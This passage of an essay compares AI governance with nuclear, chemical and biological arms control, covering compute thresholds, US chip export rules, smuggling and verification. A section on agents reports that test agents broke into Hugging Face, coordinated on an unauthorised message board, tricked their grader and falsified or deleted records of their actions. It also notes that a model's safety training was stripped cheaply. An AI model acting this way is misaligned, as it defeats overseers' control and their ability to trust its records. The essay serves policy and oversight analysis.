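- Making it takes scarce inputs or a visible plant, which tells inspectors and export officials where to look.
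- A given amount does a known amount of harm, so negotiators can decide how much is too much.
- The definition stays valid for years, because governments may need years to amend a treaty.
- Few actors matter, and most of them are states, which can sign treaties.
- Inspectors can tell peaceful uses from hostile ones.
- The thing doesn't act by itself, so controlling the people in charge of it is enough.

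The ratings below are rough, and a specialist could reasonably move several of them by a step.

| Assumption | Nuclear | Chemical | Biological | AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Countable | Holds: kilograms and missiles, though large plutonium plants are hard to measure | Partly: inspectors weigh declared chemicals, but many toxic ones are on no list | Fails: a few cells can regrow a whole stock | Partly: chips are countable, copies of a model are not |
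| Scarce inputs or visible plants | Holds: bomb material needs enrichment or reprocessing | Partly: ingredients are common, but an arsenal needs a sizeable plant | Fails: ordinary laboratories own the equipment | Partly: training a frontier model takes a huge data centre, running a copy takes much less |
| Known harm | Partly: a bomb's blast is predictable, a war's effect on climate is not | Partly: lethal doses are known, but casualties depend on wind and masks | Fails: one infection may stop there or start a pandemic | Fails: developers can't fully predict a model's abilities |
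| Lasting definition | Holds: the same two materials since 1945 | Partly: the general purpose criterion lasts, the schedules fall behind | Holds: the ban depends on purpose and names no agents | Fails: the frontier moves within months |
| Few actors, mostly states | Holds: nine armed states and few suppliers | Partly: states held the arsenals, but thousands of companies handle ingredients | Fails: very many laboratories, and one insider can be enough | Partly: a few companies lead, but anyone can download older models |
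| Distinguishable uses | Partly: the same plants make fuel and bomb material, but inspectors can measure enrichment | Partly: quantities and records often show the purpose | Fails: vaccine and weapons work look alike | Fails: one model can serve both purposes |
| Passive | Holds: material stays where people put it | Holds: wind may carry it, but it pursues no goal | Partly: germs multiply and spread, but can't plan | Fails: agents can plan, cooperate and get around controls |

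AI resembles biology more than uranium. For regulators, its main advantage over biology is that the most capable models need scarce chips and very large data centres. Its worst disadvantages are that definitions go out of date quickly and that the systems can act.

### The older weapons were never a perfect fit

Iraq's secret nuclear programme relied partly on calutrons, machines that separate isotopes with large magnets. The United States had used them in the 1940s, then abandoned them as wasteful and published much of the design. Export officials in the 1980s correctly assumed that enrichment needs large plants, but they misjudged which kind a government would choose and paid far more attention to newer methods.

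The assumption that only states matter failed in March 1995, when the religious cult Aum Shinrikyo released sarin on the Tokyo subway and killed more than a dozen people. But the cult's sarin was impure, even though it had spent a fortune and recruited trained chemists. Few private groups could have done as much, so the chemical rating is "partly" rather than "fails".

Private companies play a much bigger part in AI. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, count 51 notable machine-learning models from companies in 2023 and two from governments. They also argue that nuclear technology has clear lines between peaceful and military use, because a country can run power reactors without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium.

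Nuclear technology can serve both civilian and military purposes. Japan built its plant at Rokkasho to extract plutonium for power stations, and the centrifuges that make reactor fuel can also make bomb material. American intelligence analysts wrote in 1963 that the early stages of a plutonium weapons programme were "scarcely distinguishable from a purely peaceful program". Inspectors tell the two apart by measuring what a plant produces.

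A measurement can sometimes distinguish two objects that look the same. Under the INF Treaty, American inspectors had to tell the banned SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25. They used a neutron detector, because the SS-20's three warheads produced a different pattern from the SS-25's single warhead. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, point out that such checks rest on physical measurements that independent experts can repeat. Researchers who study the inner workings of AI models have no comparable test that experts would generally accept.

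Fujimoto and Benz also stress that nuclear weapons developed over decades, while an AI system may be out of date before negotiators finish discussing it. The chemical weapons talks lasted more than ten years. A treaty defined by purpose could stay relevant through talks that long, but one that described particular AI models or abilities probably couldn't.

### Castle Bravo and nuclear winter

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its designers expected an explosion equal to about 6 million tonnes of TNT, but the actual explosion was equal to 15 million.

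The fuel contained two forms of lithium. The designers expected lithium-6 to produce tritium, a form of hydrogen that takes part in fusion, and lithium-7 to contribute almost nothing. But fast neutrons split the lithium-7 too, producing more tritium and releasing more neutrons. Fallout reached inhabited islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat outside the declared danger zone, and one of the crew died that September.

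The designers knew exactly what they had put into the bomb, but their estimate of its yield was still wrong by a factor of two and a half. AI developers can similarly know how much data and computing power went into a model without knowing what it will be able to do. A bomb's designers can measure its yield when it explodes, but users may keep finding new abilities in a model long after its release.

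Arms control worked despite this kind of uncertainty because most treaties limited missiles and warheads rather than explosive power. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union did agree to limit explosive power, capping underground nuclear tests at the equivalent of 150,000 tonnes of TNT. Because nobody could predict yields exactly, they also agreed not to treat one or two slight, unintended breaches a year as violations. Negotiators can use an imperfect measure if they allow for error, and limits on computing power would need similar allowances.

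The climate effects of nuclear war are much more uncertain. In 1983 Carl Sagan and four colleagues calculated that smoke from burning cities could block sunlight and lower temperatures in the middle of continents to between −15 and −25°C. Three years later Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider used a model that better represented the oceans' heat and found much milder cooling, which became known as "nuclear autumn".

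Scientists still disagree about how much a smaller nuclear war would cool the climate. In 2007 Alan Robock and colleagues modelled a war between India and Pakistan with 100 Hiroshima-sized bombs. They assumed that 5 million tonnes of smoke would rise high into the atmosphere, and found that the world would cool by more than 1°C for several years. In 2018 a team at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, simulated the fires as well. They found that most of the smoke stayed too low to spread around the world, and that the effect on the climate was small. Robock's group objected that the team had modelled an area with too little to burn.

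The weapons limited by New START were equally easy to count whichever group was right, but the disagreement affects whether the limits were low enough. If 100 small bombs could ruin harvests worldwide, a limit of 1,550 deployed warheads left each side with far more than enough to cause a global catastrophe.

Both groups would agree that 100 nuclear explosions in cities would be a disaster even without cooling. Governments have not reached a similar basic agreement about the dangers of AI. Hatz finds that several researchers see this lack of consensus as a major difference from the period after Hiroshima.

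### Openness that doesn't give too much away

A state needs access to another's weapons programs to detect cheating, but the same access can help it plan an attack. Coe and Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019) that this trade-off is the main obstacle to arms control. An agreement is workable only if inspections reveal enough to show compliance without revealing so much that the inspected state becomes unsafe.

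They express this in a model. Suppose a state is considering secretly building a banned weapon, which would cost it *k*. In any period it has a probability *s* of finishing the weapon. If it doesn't finish, others have a probability *d* of detecting the attempt. In both cases the deal ends, and the state loses *R*, the reward it was getting for keeping to it. The finished weapon would be worth *G*. Leaving out the model's discount for future benefits, cheating doesn't pay as long as:

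(*s* + *d* × (1 − *s*)) × *R* ≥ *s* × *G* − *k*

With invented values of 10 percent for *s*, 10 for *R*, 60 for *G* and 1 for *k*, the right side is 5, so others need at least a 44 percent chance of detecting an attempt. If *G*, the value of the weapon, is 90 instead, the minimum rises to 78 percent.

If the state can't safely allow inspections with more than a 60 percent chance of detection, the first deal is possible, because any chance of detection between 44 and 60 percent satisfies both sides. The second deal isn't possible, even though both sides would be better off with a deal than with an arms race.

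Without the security problem, some deal would always be possible, no matter how tempting the weapon was, because a state could allow full inspection and others would see any violation at once. Coe and Vaynman conclude that fear of cheating can't by itself explain why arms control is rare, and that states must also have a reason to refuse full inspection.

By 1996, five years after the Gulf War, Iraq had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes. It still obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use the information to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. American officials had seen Iraq hide weapons work before, so they took the obstruction as a sign that it was doing so again.

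The theory gives another reason why nuclear inspectors concentrate on material. Turning finished material into a bomb takes much less space than producing the material, and a government could disguise some of the work as tests of conventional explosives. To find this work, inspectors might have to search many military bases, which would expose secrets unrelated to nuclear weapons.

### Technologies that are hard to tell apart and used everywhere

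Jane Vaynman and another political scientist, Tristan Volpe, later studied which technologies make this trade-off worst. They think two properties matter most. One is how easily others can distinguish military from civilian uses, which determines how much inspection an agreement needs. The other is how deeply the technology is embedded in the armed forces and the economy, which determines how many unrelated secrets inspectors might see.

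They tested the idea on 24 weapons technologies, some of which changed category over time.

| | Military use is easy to distinguish | Military use is hard to distinguish |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Few uses | Long-range missiles since about 1970: few obstacles to agreement | Nuclear material: agreement possible with intrusive inspections |
| Many uses | Warships and aircraft: agreement possible if checks protect other secrets | Cyber weapons, drones and modern biotechnology: a "dead zone" with almost no agreements |

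Long-range missiles moved into the easiest group. When the United States proposed a freeze in 1964, the Soviet Union used the same rockets and launch sites for missiles and space flights. American negotiators wanted to inspect both, and Moscow refused. By the early 1970s, the missiles were in underground silos, while the space rockets had grown larger and still launched from open pads. The SALT negotiators could do without inspectors. The more familiar explanation for this is better satellites, and Coe and Vaynman give it more weight. Better satellites and the separation of missiles from space rockets would both have made the missiles easier to count.

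A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. In talks on anti-satellite weapons that began in 1978, Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, and the Americans refused. By then satellites had also come to serve many military and commercial purposes, so inspecting them would have revealed a great deal. Three rounds of talks had failed by 1989, although the same two governments agreed to very intrusive inspections under the INF Treaty.

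### What the two theories predict for the BWC and AI

The United States objected that the BWC's draft protocol would miss violators and expose secrets. These are the two problems Vaynman and Volpe expect when a technology is widely used and its military uses are hard to distinguish from its civilian ones.

Vaynman and Volpe's theory explains the lack of inspections better than it explains the treaty itself. They place biotechnology in the dead zone from 1953, yet governments agreed to ban biological weapons in 1972. They count that treaty as support for the theory because its lack of verification makes it a flawed agreement. But the theory is hard to disprove if a weak treaty and no treaty both count as support.

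Coe and Vaynman's model fills part of this gap. American officials saw little military value in germ weapons, which corresponds to a small *G* in the model, and a smaller *G* lowers the chance of detection that a deal needs. The Soviet programme suggests that these officials had badly underestimated *G* for Moscow.

Vaynman and Volpe predict that the two problems will doom limits on military AI systems. Any sign of a system's purpose may be hidden in its software, and a government won't want rivals to examine software that it also uses elsewhere. AI also adds a danger to Coe and Vaynman's trade-off, because an inspector with full access to a model might be able to copy it, whereas a missile inspector can't take the missile away.

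However, Vaynman and Volpe's prediction goes beyond their evidence. They left out technologies that only support weapons or serve as components, such as microprocessors, because states usually gain little from agreeing to limit them. Much military AI is a supporting technology of this kind. If governments came to see a shared danger in it, they would have a reason to negotiate that they never had with microprocessors.

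A treaty could also focus on a part of AI that is easier to distinguish. Hatz reviews work by Hickey, who wants developers to make permitted and restricted systems technically easier to tell apart, and by Baker, who thinks verification might be manageable if it concentrates on hardware. Vaynman and Volpe suggest limiting behaviour instead of capabilities. Other parties could observe an attack without examining the software behind it, but only after the damage was done.

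### The political explanation

Some researchers put more weight on politics than on technology. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) analyses 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 in a database at Uppsala University. It sorts them by type of oversight: compliance checks by an independent body, self-reporting by states, consultation between states only, or none.

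The largest group of agreements, nearly 40 percent, has no oversight. Seventeen new agreements with independent verification date from the 1990s, and none from the 2000s. Wan and colleagues attribute the change to politics. They argue that verification requires some trust between rivals at a time when each is highly vulnerable to the other.

The 40 percent figure is weak evidence for this. Some agreements don't need inspectors, though Wan and colleagues call the lack of oversight a political choice. The 1922 naval treaty had none, because a battleship under construction is hard to mistake for a cargo ship and foreign intelligence services could keep watch. Wan and colleagues' categories are also open to dispute. They list SALT among the agreements with independent inspection, although its parties relied on their own satellites. Their analysis came out of a two-day research event, so the exact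 counts are best treated as provisional.

The timing is much better evidence. Missiles and nerve agents didn't become harder to inspect between 1995 and 2005, but governments stopped making new agreements to inspect weapons like these. They may have stopped partly because they had already dealt with the easiest cases, but a fall from 17 such agreements to none is too sharp for technology alone to explain.

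*Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that the design of enforcement matters only once two rivals are open to a deal in principle. It expresses doubt that they are today.

Politics and the security trade-off are hard to separate. Coe and Vaynman cite the INF Treaty, which became possible once the American and Soviet governments saw inspections as less dangerous. The missiles had changed little, but a Soviet government that was opening up its society had less to lose from foreign inspectors. Good relations can therefore make inspection safer as well as more welcome. But they can't make up for the lack of a reliable way to measure something, which is why governments in the friendlier 1990s agreed to inspections for chemical weapons but not for biological ones.

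### When the controlled thing acts by itself

These regimes assume that the things they control are passive, and this is the assumption AI breaks most clearly. Plutonium can leak or catch fire, but it doesn't break its own seal or alter the plant's records. Germs are less passive, since they can escape and multiply, as they did at Sverdlovsk, but they can't work out how to deceive an inspector.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a programming environment. The attack lasted several days, and the agents coordinated it through an unauthorised message board, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work for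 METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI for the investigation.

TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach* reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of them later took part in the attack. They were trying to trick an automated system that graded their work, and they found ways to falsify or delete records of their actions. OpenAI had not enabled communication between agents or internet access.

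If OpenAI had told an inspector that these agents were isolated, it would have been honest but mistaken. Nuclear inspectors mainly worry that a government will lie about its material. Inspectors of AI agents would also have to ask whether the owner knows what its systems are doing, and whether the records still show it.

According to a security specialist quoted by TechCentral.ie, researchers had given the agents roughly 200 impossible tasks, and the agents got around the restrictions instead of failing. The incident doesn't show that the agents wanted to escape human control in general, but a system can defeat a control simply because the control blocks its goal.

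Defenders of hardware controls can reasonably reply that today's agents still depend on physical computers. Klyman and Piliero note that developers need advanced chips both to train a leading model and to run it. Whoever controls the computers can cut an agent's connections or switch the machines off. After the attack, OpenAI promised tighter limits on internet access, stronger isolation and closer monitoring, all of which depend on its control of the machines.

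The agents did gain the ability to run programs on several Hugging Face servers, outside OpenAI's own computers. Moving the model itself would be different, because it would need enough suitable chips at the destination. For now, that requirement makes it reasonable to hold the owner of the computers running the model responsible. The Outer Space Treaty sets a precedent by making governments answerable for what their companies do in space. The arrangement would become much less reliable if agents could copy themselves to other computers without the owners' knowledge.

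## Computing power as a counterpart to nuclear material

Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of advanced chips. Many researchers therefore want to control AI through compute, the computing power used to train or run AI systems, much as the IAEA applies safeguards to nuclear material.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that compute is easier to control than the data, algorithms and skilled people also needed to build a model. Compute is detectable because a large training run needs a data centre that can draw as much power as a town. It is excludable because the owner of a chip can stop others from using it, whereas anyone can copy a published algorithm. It is quantifiable because officials can count chips and measure their speed. Its supply is also concentrated, since very few companies can make the best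 chips.

The weakest of these claims is that computing power can be detected. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that about 140 data centres worldwide drew more than 100 megawatts in 2023, few enough to watch by satellite. But a government could hide a data centre underground or inside a factory, and a satellite picture of a known one doesn't show what its chips are doing.

### From the lithography machine to the data centre

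Nvidia, an American company, designs most AI chips and sends the designs to TSMC in Taiwan, which prints the circuits onto silicon wafers. The finest circuits require extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes machines that print with it. These machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop. Other firms supply memory and build the finished chips into servers. Data-centre operators link thousands of servers together and use them or rent them out.

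Sastry and colleagues put Nvidia's share of the market for data-centre AI processors at over 90 percent. TSMC had about 90 percent of contract manufacturing for advanced chips in 2020, and Samsung had the rest. Google and Amazon now design their own AI chips but also depend on TSMC. By comparison, each of the dual-use goods on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

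ASML's monopoly isn't an absolute barrier. SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, has made fairly advanced chips with older lithography machines, though they cost more to make and more of them are defective.

### A chip is more like a centrifuge than like uranium

Sastry and colleagues compare making chips and training a model on them with mining uranium and enriching it. Both processes are slow and expensive, and both produce something with peaceful and harmful uses. They add in a footnote that the chip actually corresponds to a centrifuge, because it is where the processing happens.

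| Nuclear path | AI path | Where the match breaks down |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uranium ore | Training data | Anyone can copy data |
| Centrifuge | AI chip | A chip gives off no radiation and has many more uses |
| Enrichment plant | Data centre | Most data centres also do work unrelated to AI |
| Highly enriched uranium | Trained model | Copying a model costs almost nothing, but each kilogram of uranium takes the same work |

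Nuclear inspectors add up kilograms of material, but counting chips, like counting centrifuges, shows only how fast the owner could make something. To find out how much computing went into a model, an inspector would also need to know how long the chips ran and what they were used for.

### The thresholds in law

Laws measure the computation used to train a model in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. In 2025, California and New York passed laws that require the largest developers of models above 10^26 FLOP to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. President Biden had used the same threshold in a 2023 order, with a lower one of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological data,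 but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Suppose a chip can do 10^15 operations a second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume that it achieves 40 percent of this, or 4 × 10^14. For 100,000 chips:

100,000 × 4 × 10^14 = 4 × 10^19 operations a second

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^19) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

These chips would pass the EU's threshold in three days. With 1,000 chips, a developer would reach only 10^24 in the same 29 days and would need almost eight years to reach 10^26. Sastry and colleagues estimated in 2024 that renting enough computing power to reach 10^26 would cost at least $100 million, so the higher threshold applied only to large companies.

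Developers supply the figures themselves. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), the EU, the United States and Britain have no independent technical way to check them. In arms control terms, these laws provide for declaration without verification.

Thresholds also go out of date. Training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took an estimated 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so the model was over the EU's threshold before the AI Act became law. Ansari reports that the compute used for frontier training has doubled about every six months. If that continued for three years, the largest runs would be 64 times bigger, and a threshold that once covered only frontier models would also cover many ordinary ones.

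### The same ability for less compute

Researchers keep finding ways to train an equally good model with fewer operations. If the compute needed falls by a factor of three each year, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take 27 times less in three years:

10^26 ÷ (3 × 3 × 3) ≈ 3.7 × 10^24

That is below even the EU's threshold. If it falls sixfold each year, the figure after three years is about 4.6 × 10^23.

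| Yearly fall in compute needed | Compute needed after three years | Time on 1,000 of the chips above |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10^26 | About 8 years |
| 1.8 times | 1.7 × 10^25 | About 16 months |
| 3 times | 3.7 × 10^24 | About 3.5 months |
| 6 times | 4.6 × 10^23 | About 2 weeks |

Published estimates of how quickly the compute needed for a given level of AI performance falls vary widely. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues, working with the research group Epoch AI, estimated that for language models it had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen. This means it fell by a factor of a little under three each year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. An earlier OpenAI study of image recognition found a slower rate, a factor of about 1.7 a year. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in January 2025 that the factor had reached about four a year.

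The V3 model from the Chinese company DeepSeek provides a rough check. It was released in December 2024, 21 months after GPT-4. Applying the usual formula to the model size and amount of training text that DeepSeek reported gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a sixth of the estimate for GPT-4. Training compute therefore fell by a factor of about 2.8 a year between the two models, and V3 did better on most tests.

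None of these figures measures how quickly the computing power needed for a dangerous ability, such as designing a pathogen, is falling. The published studies mostly measure how well a model predicts text or labels pictures. But even at the slowest rate they report, the computing power needed to match a training run of 10^26 operations would fall almost fivefold in three years.

The IAEA's significant quantity for plutonium, 8 kg, doesn't shrink in this way. A better bomb design can use somewhat less plutonium, but physics sets a minimum, and 8 kg is still a sensible unit after decades of use. Nobody has found a comparable minimum for the compute that a given AI ability requires.

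Some AI abilities have never needed much computing power. Sastry and colleagues note that AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than human experts can, took less than 10^23 FLOP to train. They think compute controls suit risks from a few enormous general models but would largely miss a small, specialised model that could help design a pathogen.

### Copied weights

A trained model is a file of numbers called weights. A trillion weights, at two bytes each, take up 2 terabytes, which fits on a drive the size of a phone. Someone who steals the file, or downloads it after the developer publishes it, can use the model without the computing power needed to train it.

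Sastry and colleagues consider this a serious limit to the nuclear comparison. Information about bomb design has leaked many times, but a country that has it still needs uranium or plutonium. Model weights are closer to that material than to the design information. If somebody steals 8 kg of plutonium, the owner's accounts may show the loss, but copying a model leaves the owner's file unchanged.

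Safety training doesn't reliably prevent misuse of a copied model either. Meta published the weights of its Llama 2 Chat model, which it had trained to refuse harmful requests. With one graphics chip and $200, researchers retrained the model to answer the vast majority of them.

The American government did try to control weights directly. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) describes the AI Diffusion Rule, a January 2025 regulation that covered the unpublished weights of advanced models. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, and it formally removed the control on weights in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

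### Scattered training and compute at the time of use

A hundred sites with 1,000 chips each could in principle do the same work as one site with 100,000. Each smaller site would draw only a megawatt or two, so satellites would be much less likely to spot it. But chips training one model have to exchange results constantly, and links between distant sites are slow. Engineers partly get around this by having each site work alone for longer between exchanges.

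In 2024 Sastry and colleagues called training on a very large number of scattered chips technically infeasible. Later that year Prime Intellect, an American start-up, trained a model with 10 billion weights on machines on three continents. By the usual formula, the training took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a thousandth of 10^26. This showed that training on scattered chips works on a small scale, but a government wanting to hide a frontier run would still need a huge number of chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) includes scattered collections of chips, along with hidden data centres, among the things inspectors would have to rule out.

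Training compute thresholds also miss the compute a model uses after training. Many newer models work through a problem at length before answering, and they often do better when they work longer. A developer could improve a model's answers by using a hundred times as much compute on each one, without adding to the training total. The owner of a large data centre could also run thousands of copies of the model at once.

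This last problem is partly an argument for compute controls. A thief may need only a few chips to ask a copied model questions, but would need a great many to run thousands of copies for months. Controls on chips could limit such large-scale use even where they do nothing to limit small-scale use.

### What defenders of compute controls reply

Regulators could respond by lowering the thresholds as algorithms improve. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), which calls for a way to halt the largest training runs, suggests that experts meet regularly to revise the limit. They would test new models on a broad set of tasks and lower the limit whenever a new model matched an earlier one's performance using less compute. The EU's law already lets the European Commission change its threshold without new legislation.

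Lowering the threshold works for a while, but eventually it covers far too many people. A threshold that starts at 10^26 and falls threefold each year reaches 10^23 in a little over six years. If it falls sixfold each year, it gets there in under four. A laboratory with 100 of the chips in the example could pass 10^23 in 29 days, so regulators would be supervising universities and small companies.

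Another reply is to count chips instead of training runs. A register of chips would not depend on developers' reports, and it would also cover training spread across many sites and heavy use of trained models. It could start at the factories, since few companies make these chips. Sastry and colleagues estimate that AI chips for data centres made up less than 1 percent of advanced chips in 2022 and about one in 400,000 of all chips, so a register could exclude almost all computers.

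Counting chips seems more durable than counting FLOP, though it has gaps too. Factories have already shipped millions of chips that no international body has registered. New chips are faster, so a register would have to record each chip's performance as well as the number of chips. A determined developer might also link many gaming chips, which the register would leave out.

Defenders can also argue that a dangerous ability will spread as it gets cheaper, but that compute controls may delay this and give people time to prepare. Sastry and colleagues raise this tentatively, among their open questions for research. For example, if only a few large companies can build a model that finds flaws in software, they have perhaps two or three years to help others repair the flaws before many more people can build one.

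That modest claim is probably correct, but the delay is worth little unless somebody uses it. Uranium controls also only cause delay, since a determined state can eventually build its own enrichment plant. In some cases that delay has lasted decades, because enrichment has not become three times easier every year.

### American controls on AI chips since 2022

Governments have so far used the chip supply chain mainly to hold back rivals. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports, restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. The rule set limits on a chip's speed and on how fast it could exchange data with other chips. Nvidia began selling China the H800, which exchanged data more slowly, until a second rule stopped those sales in October 2023. DeepSeek trained its V3 model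 on about 2,000 H800s.

BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) later loosened the policy. It ended the presumption that the government would refuse to license the H200, a chip more powerful than the H800, and from 15 January 2026 officials judged each application separately. The exporter had to show that American customers would not have to wait longer for chips, and that sales of the product to China would not exceed half of its American sales. An independent American laboratory had to test a sample from each shipment.

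Chinese companies could also rent chips that they could not buy. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced American chips, as companies there built data centres to serve Chinese customers. In May 2026 BIS issued guidance that a Chinese-owned company needs a licence even if located outside China, but the guidance didn't settle whether such a company could rent chips owned by someone else.

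A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 covers rented computing power. Exporters need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere in the world will give companies based in China or certain other countries access to more than a set amount of computing power. The limit equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Linked data centres count as one, so an operator can't avoid the limit by splitting the chips between sites.

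At 40 percent utilization, 750 H100s would need more than ten years to reach 10^26 FLOP and nearly 13 months to reach 10^25. The limit is therefore far below what a frontier training run needs, and it will also apply to companies that only want to run existing models. The rule exempts systems that recommend products or posts to customers.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, except to American-owned companies that meet reporting conditions. Operators already serving Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days to get a licence.

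Its legal basis is uncertain. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had previously advised that its export rules did not cover providing computing capacity, because the provider ships nothing to the user, and had supported a bill that would have given it the power to regulate such services. BIS now maintains that its 2023 rule already covered renting out computing capacity. That is hard to reconcile with its earlier advice, and companies that relied on the advice have good reason to object.

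In the quarter ending 25 October 2026, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the generation that includes the H200. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said these shipments had stopped. She gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

### Smuggling and the effect on Chinese models

Nobody knows how many chips have reached China illegally. In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated the number for 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median of 140,000. The range is wide because chips are hard to track once they have been sold. If all 140,000 were as fast as the chips in the example and sat in one data centre, they could complete a 10^26 run in three weeks, but in practice they would have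 been spread among many buyers.

Customs officers can find nuclear material with radiation detectors, but a smuggled chip looks like any other electronic part. Serial numbers help only if they stay on the right machine. dpa-AFX's *Neue US-Einschränkungen für Export von KI-Chips* reports an American indictment alleging that smugglers used hair dryers to move serial-number labels onto dummy servers while the real servers went to China.

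The Indian Express's *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China* reports on a study that found numerical patterns in the published weights of leading Chinese models. The patterns suggest that developers trained the models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States has never allowed China to buy. The study doesn't show whether the developers smuggled the chips or rented them abroad. Other researchers would need to test the method before anyone used it as proof of a violation.

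If the study is right, the controls leaked, but Chinese developers still preferred American chips to Chinese ones. Martin Lau, the president of the Chinese technology company Tencent, said the November rule "sets everyone back in China." DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said in 2024 that his company's problem was the chip ban rather than money. These statements are evidence that the controls hurt Chinese developers. The success of Chinese models is weaker evidence that the controls failed, because nobody can observe how good those models would have been with unlimited chips.

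### The case for and against the controls

Supporters of export controls argue that compute is the one input to AI that the United States and its allies can withhold, and that a delay of even a year or two matters when models improve so quickly. They also note that China's armed forces could use advanced AI. Smuggling chips or renting computing power costs more than buying chips openly, so controls can slow a rival even if it finds ways around them.

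Critics reply that shortages push Chinese companies to find more efficient ways to use chips, which they can then share with everyone. The controls also affect harmless uses and other countries' businesses. China's foreign ministry called the November rule "economic coercion" and accused Washington of interfering in its trade with third countries. The rules have also changed so often that a company building a data centre in Malaysia had to guess which customers would be legal by the time it opened.

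The controls have probably slowed Chinese developers, though nobody has measured by how much. They are much weaker as protection against a global catastrophe, because they don't limit what American companies train. BIS says the purpose of its January rule is to maintain American technological superiority. The NPT is also one-sided, but it offered something in return to the countries it restricted.

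The most serious long-term danger of denying China chips is that it could end the concentration of the supply chain, which makes compute attractive to regulators. Sastry and colleagues warn that denial strengthens China's reasons to build a complete supply chain of its own. Building one would be extremely difficult and could take many years, but if China succeeded, no group of governments could control advanced chips without its agreement.

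## Checking compliance with an agreement on AI

Suppose the United States, China and other governments agreed to notify each other before anyone starts a training run of more than 10^26 FLOP. This would be one of the mildest rules a treaty on frontier AI could contain, since any run would be allowed if it were announced. But to check compliance, inspectors would have to establish that no unannounced run had passed the threshold anywhere.

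Baker and colleagues divide this kind of checking into four tasks. Inspectors must confirm that declared work is what its owner says it is, that it obeys the rules, that known data centres aren't also doing undeclared work, and that there are no data centres they don't know about. A cheat will choose the violation that inspectors are least likely to catch, so the system is about as good as its weakest part. If inspectors had a 95 percent chance of catching a violation in three of the tasks and a 30 percent chance in the fourth, a sensible cheat would have about a 30 percent chance of being caught.

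### One rule, from declaration to search

Each government would start by listing its large data centres, giving each one's owner, number of chips and, in confidence, main jobs. Baker and colleagues propose covering only work that needs thousands of chips for several months, which would exempt most universities. A centre with 20,000 of the chips in the earlier example, each doing about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, could pass 10^26 operations in about 145 days, so it would have to be listed.

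Inspectors then confirm the number of chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes two ways to do this. Inspectors could visit, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. This could begin at once if governments allowed it. The second way is to send signals to each chip from servers at known places and use the reply times to work out roughly where it is. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within a thousandth of a second means that the chip is within 150 km of the server. But the chip signs its replies with a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location.

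Inspectors can test a random sample of chips instead of every one. If a country declared a million chips but had replaced 10,000 with dummies, testing 300 at random would give about a 95 percent chance of finding a dummy. Inspectors would need to run a program on each sampled chip rather than rely on its serial number, because smugglers have already moved serial-number labels onto dummy servers. Counting is the easiest step in the sequence, and much easier than measuring plutonium in a large plant, because chips come in whole units.

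Finding out what the chips are doing is harder. Training a model and answering users' questions draw electricity in different patterns, which a sensor can record. Ansari reports that software has recognised AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten types of model, but the operators weren't trying to hide the training.

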